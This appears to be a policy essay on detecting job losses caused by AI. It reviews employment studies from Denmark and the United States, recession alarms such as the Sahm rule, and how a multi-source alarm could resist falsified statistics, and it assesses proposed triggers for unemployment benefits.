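An exposure score only shows that an employer could use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found out which Danish employers had adopted it. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, accounting and software development, at 7,000 workplaces. They then linked the answers to each worker's pay and hours in Denmark's official registers.

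The study found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not reduced their young staff any more than workplaces that didn't. Workers who used chatbots had no measurable change in average pay or hours, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

This is strong evidence that early chatbots were not yet replacing young Danish workers, but the comparison is imperfect. About 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where their employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, so the comparison group was partly affected too. The records also end in December 2024, and the decline in the stricter American comparison became clear only that year.

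By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that had adopted AI compared with firms that hadn't, while senior employment hardly changed. They infer adoption from job ads for people to implement AI. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such ads capture the use of general tools such as chatbots, which firms can install without a specialist.

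### Household-survey studies

Researchers who use the household survey have mostly found no clear effect. The Budget Lab compared how the mix of occupations changed in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how it changed after computers and the internet arrived. It changed slightly faster this time, but the acceleration began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed almost constant, and people from exposed occupations did not make up a growing share of the unemployed. Brookings quotes the researchers' warning that they could miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would notice if the house were burning down. A follow-up in 2026 adjusted for other differences between exposed and less exposed occupations and again found no effect.

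Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, found that unemployment had risen less among exposed workers than among others.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers whose recorded-use score is zero. The difference had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they could detect an increase of about one percentage point, which is more than 400,000 people in a quarter of the American labor force.

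They did find a possible sign of weaker hiring. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% lower than in 2022. The drop is barely statistically significant, and young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. Job starts are worth tracking because unemployment figures for exposed workers leave out graduates with no previous occupation.

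### What "no clear effect" leaves open

Results like these don't rule out that employers turned all the time saved by AI into job losses (see the section on hours). Meng and Chen put the upper limit at about 0.39 hours of work lost for each hour of AI use, just above the 0.36 hours that workers say they save.

They began by recalculating the Budget Lab's comparison with household-survey data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in exposed occupations had grown 1.3% relative to other occupations, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 5.0% to a rise of 7.6%. Their figures imply that workers in exposed occupations spent about 12.8 percentage points more of their working time using AI. Dividing the largest plausible fall by this difference gives the limit:

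5.0% ÷ 12.8% ≈ 0.39

If all the saved time had turned into job losses, employment in exposed occupations would have fallen by about 4.6% (0.36 × 12.8%). That is within the margin of error of Meng and Chen's best estimate, which is a slight gain in jobs.

The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is small. In one variant of the comparison, an earlier calculation with 499 random resamplings of the data appeared to exclude full conversion into job losses, but that result did not hold when Meng and Chen used almost two million resamplings.

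Their result also depends on several assumptions:

- **AI use rises in proportion to the exposure score.** An occupation with twice the score must use AI for twice as much of its time. If use rose at least 10% more steeply than this, the data would exclude full conversion. Across 22 broad occupational groups, use rose much less steeply, which would leave even more room for hidden job losses. But these groups are too broad to test the assumption properly.
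- **Every occupation responds in the same way.** An hour of AI use must have the same proportional effect on jobs for accountants as for translators.
- **Job losses don't spill over.** If displaced workers move into less exposed occupations, the comparison overstates the loss.
- **Nothing else affects exposed occupations differently.** Interest rates, remote work and graduate hiring could all break this assumption.
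- **The two surveys describe similar people.** The data on AI use and the data on employment come from different samples.

The exact limit depends on so many assumptions that it is not very reliable. But a margin of error of five or six percentage points is wide compared with the effect AI could plausibly have had so far. Meng and Chen recommend that surveys report hours of AI use for each occupation, which would make a finding of no effect more informative.

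### How a large fall becomes a small one

The small share of workers who are both young and in exposed occupations explains most of the apparent disagreement between the ADP study and the household surveys. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 were 7.4% of workers in November 2022, and the two most exposed groups of occupations employed 66% of workers. Assuming young people were spread across occupations like everyone else, 4.9% of all workers were both young and exposed.

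| Workers aged 22–25 | Share of all workers | Change by June 2026 | Effect on total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In exposed occupations | 4.9% | −11% | −0.54% |
| In other occupations | 2.5% | +10% | +0.25% |
| Both | 7.4% | −4% | −0.29% |

An 11% fall in employment among exposed young workers lowers total employment by about half a percent over three and a half years. Of roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, that is about 725,000, or 17,000 a month. The true national number is probably lower, since the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The payroll survey can't reliably detect a monthly change smaller than about 122,000 jobs.

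The decline is almost as hard to see within the exposed occupations. If young people's employment there had grown 10%, as their peers' did, it would be 21 points higher. Because young people are only 7.4% of the workers, the shortfall is about 1.6% of all jobs in those occupations. Meng and Chen's recalculation of the Budget Lab comparison can't rule out a fall three times that size. The household surveys therefore provide good evidence against mass displacement of workers of all ages, but very little evidence about whether it is getting harder for beginners to enter these occupations.

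### Early warning from a disputed comparison

If AI is behind the decline among young workers, the ADP study is the closest thing so far to an early warning. It identifies the age group and occupations affected while total employment still looks normal. But the first version appeared in August 2025, more than a year after the decline probably became statistically clear. The monthly dashboard should shorten that delay.

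The warning is also easy to interrupt or dismiss. It depends on ADP continuing to share detailed payroll records, and the evidence about how people use AI depends on Anthropic continuing to publish it. Losing access to the Labor Department's task lists would matter less, because they change slowly and researchers can keep using old copies. A government that disliked the results could dismiss them without falsifying anything, by quoting the economists who blame interest rates, remote work or the business cycle, some of whom may be right.

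The comparison could also understate job losses during a severe automation shock. It measures the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations, so it works best while AI affects only some of them. Suppose AI improved so quickly that employment fell 15% in exposed occupations and 12% in the rest. The estimated effect would be 3 points, less than half the 7 points in the claims handler example, although far more people would have lost their jobs. In that case, total employment would be a better guide than any comparison between occupations.

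## Combining indicators into an alarm that no single office controls

An alarm is a fixed rule that turns statistics into a warning, such as "warn when unemployment has risen by half a point." None of the indicators described so far is at once early, specific to AI and hard to tamper with, so an alarm for AI job losses would have to use several.

### How to judge an alarm

An alarm's hit rate is the share of real shocks in which it goes off. Its false alarm rate is the share of shock-free months in which it goes off. Its lead time is how long it goes off before most of the damage occurs. Lowering the threshold usually improves the hit rate and the lead time but causes more false alarms.

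No country has had an AI automation shock yet, so nobody can measure these numbers for an AI alarm. Economists have measured them for recession alarms, which use much of the same data.

### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, designed the best-known recession alarm. It uses only the unemployment rate:

Sahm reading = average rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

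A reading of at least 0.5 percentage points signals that a recession has started. Suppose the lowest three-month average of the past year was 4.0% and the latest three rates are 4.2%, 4.5% and 4.8%. Their average is 4.5%, so the reading is exactly 0.5.

Michaillat and Saez (2024) found in *Has the Recession Started?* that the rule detected all nine American recessions between 1960 and 2022 without a false alarm. On average, its signal came 2.1 months after the recession began, though in 1974 it took six months. That is late for a warning, but the committee that officially dates American recessions is slower, taking 6.3 months on average and 11 in 2008 (Michaillat, 2025, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, since updated with data to August 2026).

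The record looks perfect partly because the threshold was chosen to fit those years. In 1959 the reading reached 0.6 without a recession, and in 1934 it reached about 4. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found that the rule detected only 4 of Japan's 11 recessions.

In July 2024 the Sahm rule reading was 0.53 if calculated from the published unemployment rates, which are rounded to one decimal place, and 0.49 if calculated from unrounded ones. By August it was above the 0.5 threshold either way, but no recession followed. Fortune (2024) reported Sahm's explanation that her rule can't distinguish between more people looking for work and employers needing fewer workers. Immigration had raised the number of people looking for work.

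The rule nearly gave another signal in late 2025. Unemployment was 4.6% in November, and economists at Moody's said the threshold was close, according to Fortune (2025). FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (2026) puts the reading at 0.43 that month. The reading fell to 0.07 by June 2026, and EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures on Nov. 6* (2026) gives it as zero. Employ America's *It Wasn’t a Recession* (2026) attributes much of the earlier rise in unemployment to more people aged 30 to 64 joining the labor force, but it also finds real weakness, concentrated among people under 30. A national alarm that correctly signals no recession can therefore still miss young people who can't find a first job.

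### When displaced workers stop looking

The Sahm rule has a worse problem with AI displacement, because it relies on the unemployment rate, which excludes people who have stopped looking for work. In October 2026, 163.6 million people were employed and 7.1 million were unemployed. Suppose AI displaces 2 million of the employed, none of them finds another job, and nothing else changes. The table shows the effect once all three months in the rule's average come after the displacement.

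| Share of displaced workers who stop looking | Unemployment rate | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.2 |
| Half | 4.8% | 0.6 |
| Three-quarters | 4.5% | 0.3 |
| All | 4.2% | 0.05 |

If more than about 60% stop looking for work, the reading stays below 0.5 and the alarm never goes off. A share that high is realistic, because in the American towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports, people leaving the labor force accounted for about 70% of the fall in employment.

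*As Older Workers Retire, Labor Costs Ease* (2026), from the investment firm PIMCO, describes a similar pattern, in which participation fell by one percentage point between December 2025 and July 2026 while unemployment drifted lower. New population estimates account for 0.4 points of that decline and retirement for some of the rest, so the decline is weak evidence of displacement. But the Sahm rule did not trigger, and it would not have done so even if AI had caused the whole decline.

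Michaillat and Saez proposed a faster rule, the Michez rule. It adds a second reading, which measures how far the three-month average of job openings has fallen from its highest point in the past year, and uses the smaller of the two readings. Random jumps in unemployment and in job openings seldom coincide, so the smaller reading is less noisy and the threshold can be 0.3 instead of 0.5. Between 1960 and 2022, the rule signaled recessions an average of 0.8 months after they started.

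But the smaller reading misses workers who give up looking for work. If employers stop advertising jobs and the people they would have hired never start looking, openings fall but unemployment stays flat, so the smaller reading is zero. An AI alarm should use the employment-to-population ratio, adjusted for aging, instead of the unemployment rate.

### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

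Suppose an automation shock begins in 1% of months, and an alarm has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 months there are 10 shocks, and the alarm catches 8. It also goes off in 5% of the other 990 months, or about 50 times.

8 ÷ (8 + 49.5) = 14%

Six out of seven warnings would be false, even though the alarm is fairly good. Ordinary months outnumber shocks by so much that even a small error rate produces mostly false warnings.

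We could add a second alarm that is just as good and warn only when both go off. If their errors are independent, both go off in 64% of months with a shock (0.8 × 0.8) and 0.25% of months without one (0.05 × 0.05). In 1,000 months, that is 6.4 correct warnings and 2.5 false ones.

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 2.5) = 72%

The cost is that the pair misses more than a third of shocks, while each alarm alone misses a fifth.

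A recession weakens this result because it sets off both alarms. The United States has had 15 recessions since April 1929, which is about 13 per 1,000 months. Suppose both alarms go off at the start of 10 of those 13. Each still has 49.5 false alarms, but 10 of them now coincide with the other's because of recessions, and about 1.6 more coincide by chance.

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 11.6) = 36%

Two alarms that agree are then right about one time in three. Adding a third alarm, such as one based on hours worked, would hardly improve this, because hours also fall in recessions. Adding a comparison between occupations more and less exposed to AI would help more, though that comparison has its own weaknesses and can fail in a severe shock.

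Two alarms can also fail together if one office produces the data for both. Michaillat treats unemployment and job openings as independent because they come from separate surveys. That is reasonable for sampling errors, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics now runs both surveys, so a hiring freeze at the bureau or a bad commissioner could damage both. Before 2001, the job openings figures came from private organizations' counts of newspaper advertisements. Replacing the official job openings survey with data from online job advertisements would separate the two sources again.

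### One wage bill, several sets of records

Separate custodians are useful because their numbers have to fit together:

wage bill = jobs × average hours × average hourly pay

If the official figures show 1% more jobs, an unchanged workweek and 3% higher hourly pay, the wage bill has grown by 4.0% (1.01 × 1.03 − 1). The wages that employers report to state unemployment insurance offices should also grow by about 4%, as should withheld taxes after adjusting for changes in tax law. A gap between taxes and wages is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove anything.

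Anyone can make a simpler check of the job count alone. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) plots official private employment alongside ADP's count and the preliminary benchmark. The December chart shows both the official series and ADP's slowing, which makes it less likely that the weak November report was a fluke.

### A job count inflated by 150,000 a month

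Suppose that from January 2027 the country loses a net 100,000 jobs a month to AI, and officials add 150,000 imaginary private-sector jobs to each month's change. The published reports show a gain of 50,000 jobs every month. By December the count is 1.8 million too high, or 1.1% of roughly 160 million jobs.

The estimates in the table assume that no one has manipulated any of the other records and that their ordinary errors are about as large as in recent years.

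| Source | What it would show | When |
|---|---|---|
| ADP's monthly count | A gap of 600,000 by April | May 2027 |
| Household survey | A gap of about 1 million by July | August 2027 |
| Quarterly employment census | A gap of 450,000 by March, then 900,000 by June | September and December 2027 |
| Benchmark revision | 450,000 too many jobs, then another 1.8 million | Late summer 2027 and 2028 |
| Withheld taxes | About $3.5 billion a month too little by December | Not clear within a year |
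| New unemployment claims | At most about 11,500 more a week | Probably never |

The first suspicion would come from comparing official job growth with ADP's count. In the first half of 2025, the initial official estimates of job growth exceeded ADP's by about half a million, though nobody had falsified anything. In this example, the gap would exceed half a million in the fourth month.

The household survey is noisier. Over six months or more, it can detect a change in employment of roughly a million people, if its margin of error for employment grows as its margin for participation does. The bureau also produces this figure, so it would be publishing evidence against itself, but outsiders can recompute the figure from the survey's anonymous answers.

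The quarterly employment census would provide the strongest evidence. The March figures would show an error of 450,000 jobs after three months. The June figures, due around December, would show a larger error in six months than the worst recent benchmark revision found in a whole year. By then AI would have eliminated more than a million jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes this census too, so officials might delay it, but the states would still have the original records.

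Job losses of this size wouldn't stand out in withheld taxes. Receipts would fall short by about $10 billion over the last three months of the year, but in the first half of 2026, growth in three months of receipts differed from its average by as much as $15 billion. Unemployment claims would be even less useful. If all 100,000 monthly losses were layoffs and half of those workers applied for benefits, weekly claims would rise from 194,000 to about 206,000, which is a normal level.

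### What would escape

A single false report could easily escape detection. Officials could add 150,000 jobs just before an election and remove them two months later as a routine revision. According to Econbrowser, the first and third estimates for a month in 2025 differed by 53,000 jobs on average, and the revisions to May and June were more than twice that, so a correction of 150,000 would look careless but would not prove fraud.

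Small, steady inflation of the job count could last much longer. At 50,000 extra jobs a month, the gap with ADP would take ten months to reach half a million, and the benchmark revision might not expose the inflation either. People would most likely conclude that the bureau needed a better method.

A falsifier who overstated jobs by 1.1% could also pass the wage bill check by understating average hourly pay by 1.1%. The total would then match both the tax receipts and the wages in the state records. The job count in those records would still be lower than the published figure, so this trick would delay discovery only if outsiders relied on tax receipts.

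Accounting identities don't help when officials misclassify unemployed people as out of the labor force, openly change a definition or stop publishing. The job count, withheld taxes and state wage records all omit freelancers, so the three could agree even while thousands of freelance translators lost their income.

### A practical design

An alarm could give one vote to each of five series and go off when at least three have passed their thresholds.

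| Series | Who could falsify or stop it |
|---|---|
| Payroll job count | Federal officials |
| Employment-to-population ratio, adjusted for aging | Federal officials |
| New unemployment claims, added up from the states' own reports | Each state, for its own figures |
| Jobs by age and occupation at ADP's clients | ADP |
| Online job advertisements | The job sites |

If each series has an 80% hit rate, a 5% false alarm rate and independent errors, an alarm that requires signals from three of five series catches 94% of shocks, and 89% of its warnings are correct. Requiring a majority therefore works better than requiring two alarms to agree. Recessions would push the share of correct warnings below half, for the same reason as before.

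Voting also limits what one custodian can do. If federal officials kept both of their series below the thresholds, the alarm could still work, but it would sound only if all three of the others crossed theirs, and its hit rate would fall to 51%. If they controlled three of the five series, they could switch the alarm off. Two series should therefore count as separate only if nobody can give orders to both custodians.

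The alarm's rules have to be public before the first reading. They should state the thresholds, the averaging method and the date of each calculation, and any change should require a year's notice. Otherwise whoever runs the alarm can adjust it after seeing the data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already publishes the rules it uses to classify its 12 signs of economic transformation, although it doesn't combine the signs into a single alarm.

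Several universities should save every series on the day it comes out. FRED's version of the Sahm rule, for example, uses the unemployment rates that were available at the time. Saved copies let anyone check whether an alarm would have gone off on the original data or only on the revised data. They also show when a custodian has rewritten its past figures, as ADP did in January 2026.

The code should be public too, so that different groups can run it on the saved data. If a university in Texas and one in Massachusetts get different results, one of them has made a mistake or altered the data.

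The alarm needs a rule for missing data. FRED has no Sahm reading for October 2025 because the government shutdown prevented the household survey. If every missing series counted as a vote, a shutdown that stopped several federal series at once would nearly set off the alarm by itself. But ignoring missing series would reward a government for withholding bad news. A reasonable compromise is to issue a separate data warning after one missed release and count the series as a vote after two in a row. Under this rule, the household survey would have caused a data warning in 2025 but no vote.

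### Objections

A five-part alarm is harder to explain than the unemployment rate. In a policy framework published in June, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) recommends unemployment as the main trigger for government action because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. Being easy to understand is a serious advantage, since a politician can easily dismiss a warning that voters don't understand. The best solution is probably to publish a short list showing which of the five series have passed their thresholds, which readers can follow without knowing the formula.

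Shared benchmarks are a harder problem, since ADP's national figures depend on the official employment census. The alarm could instead use the unweighted change in employment at the same ADP clients over time. Those clients wouldn't represent the whole country, but the alarm only has to detect a change, so it doesn't need a national total.

The choice of thresholds leaves a lot of room for error or bias. Michaillat built 95,832 recession indicators by smoothing and combining unemployment and job openings in different ways. With suitable thresholds, 1,028 of them identify all 15 recessions since 1929 without a mistake. None of these uses unemployment alone. Someone who wanted an alarm to go off more or less readily could choose among these rules and still point to a perfect record.

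To choose among them, Michaillat repeatedly hid the most recent part of the data, selected rules using the earlier part, and tested them on the hidden part. Selecting the rules that warned earliest gave the worst results. His preferred procedure would have given its first warning an average of 5.2 months before the official announcement, but it also falsely signaled a recession during the 2023–24 slowdown.

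Michaillat and Saez's own rule shows how much a threshold can matter. It has a lower threshold of 0.3, below which it gives no signal, and an upper one above which a recession is certain. The probability of recession rises evenly between them. In August 2024 the reading was 0.54:

(0.54 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 48%

The upper threshold of 0.8, which fits recessions since 1960, gave an even chance of a recession that did not happen. Fitting recessions since 1929 requires a threshold of 0.6, which raises the probability to 80% with the same data.

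Designers of an AI alarm have no past AI shocks to learn from, so they would have to borrow thresholds from recessions or guess. Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* objects to treating one side of a threshold as safe and the other as dangerous. Publishing the indicator readings along with the votes would partly address that objection, but any rule that triggers a payment still needs a cutoff or a formula.

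### When money depends on the alarm

The United States already has an alarm that triggers payments. Most states provide up to 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, and the Extended Benefits program of 1970 automatically adds more when a state's unemployment is high, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. The basic trigger is the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming benefits. It must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can also choose a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, with a threshold that starts at 6.5%.

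These triggers suit a short recession better than lasting displacement. In November 2026 about 1.73 million people were claiming benefits, or 1.1% of covered workers. To reach 5% nationally, claims would have to rise to about 7.8 million, more than the number of people unemployed in October. Almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people didn't apply for benefits in 2022, according to a finding cited in Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

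The comparison with earlier years is also a problem when job losses last. If AI kept a state's insured rate at 5.5% for three years, the rate would no longer be 120% of its previous level, and the extra weeks would end under the basic trigger even though the jobs hadn't come back.

State triggers are also noisier than national ones. In *Stop Applying My Recession Rule to Individual States*, Sahm warns that a state's unemployment can rise because workers are moving there. Anthropic says the Extended Benefits triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions on top of them. NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights, says in *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026) that it was too late for thorough reform in spring 2020, when weekly claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million.

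Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would change the triggers or create new ones.

| Proposal | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act (July 2025) | New state triggers based on average total unemployment | Extended benefits start, with no compulsory 13-week gap between periods |
| AI Dividend (April 2026) | Sustained falls in participation, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or productivity growth without job growth | Direct payments |
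| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, or above historical peaks | Increasing support, from retraining to long-term income |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (August 2026) | A rise in the unemployment rate | A higher tax on AI companies, which pays for jobs |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (October 2026) | Unemployment of 8.5% | Up to 52 weeks of benefits |

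The details of the first bill are from the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) and a summary by the Office of Sen. Bennet (2025). Senator Ron Wyden introduced the October bill, which has an 8.5% trigger according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). If the labor force stayed at October's size, 7.4 million more people would have to be unemployed to reach that trigger. If 60% of displaced workers stopped looking for work, AI would have to displace about 16 million people first. A trigger that high would provide support during a disaster, but too late to serve as an early warning.

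Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes the AI Dividend, proposed by a New York state legislator who was running for Congress. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists its triggers, which include a "sustained decline" in labor force participation. That would count workers who give up looking for a job, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. But aging has lowered headline participation for most of the past 25 years, so the trigger would need an age adjustment to be meaningful.

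Under the August bill, AI companies would pay more when unemployment rose, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This would give them a direct interest in a low unemployment figure. They have little chance to influence the household survey behind that figure, but a trigger based on AI usage data would depend on numbers they collect themselves.

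Governments have similar incentives. Argentina's government saved money on index-linked debt by understating inflation, and a federal government that pays for extended benefits saves money when unemployment stays just below the trigger for them. Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits. States would then gain from a high unemployment figure, and the federal government from a low one. State offices count the claims and a federal agency produces the unemployment rate, which helps because each side has a reason to check the other's numbers.

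A government can also lower the insured unemployment rate legally. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026) reports a proposed rule that would make people search for more jobs each week to receive benefits. There may be good reasons for the rule, but if it led some people to stop claiming, Extended Benefits would also be less likely to start.

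A sliding scale would reduce the reward for slightly altering an indicator. Suppose benefits rose evenly from 26 weeks at a Sahm reading of 0.3 to 52 weeks at 0.8. In July 2024, the rounded reading of 0.53 would have given 38 weeks and the unrounded 0.49 about 36. With a single cutoff at 0.5, rounding alone would have decided whether people got 26 weeks or 52.

Using the alarm to pay for general unemployment support, rather than aid only for workers displaced by AI, would also remove the need to establish whether AI caused the job losses. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance because nobody knows which workers AI will affect. People who lose their jobs in a recession need income as much as those displaced by AI, so it would do little harm if a recession set off the alarm. The mistake would be serious if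 the alarm triggered measures suited only to AI, such as a tax on AI companies or limits on how quickly firms can adopt AI. Those measures need evidence that AI caused the job losses, and no current indicator provides it reliably.

Any law that uses an indicator to trigger payments should also state what happens when the indicator isn't published. If payments can't start without a new figure, a government can save money by not publishing one. Starting payments automatically after two missed releases would give the government a reason to keep the survey going.
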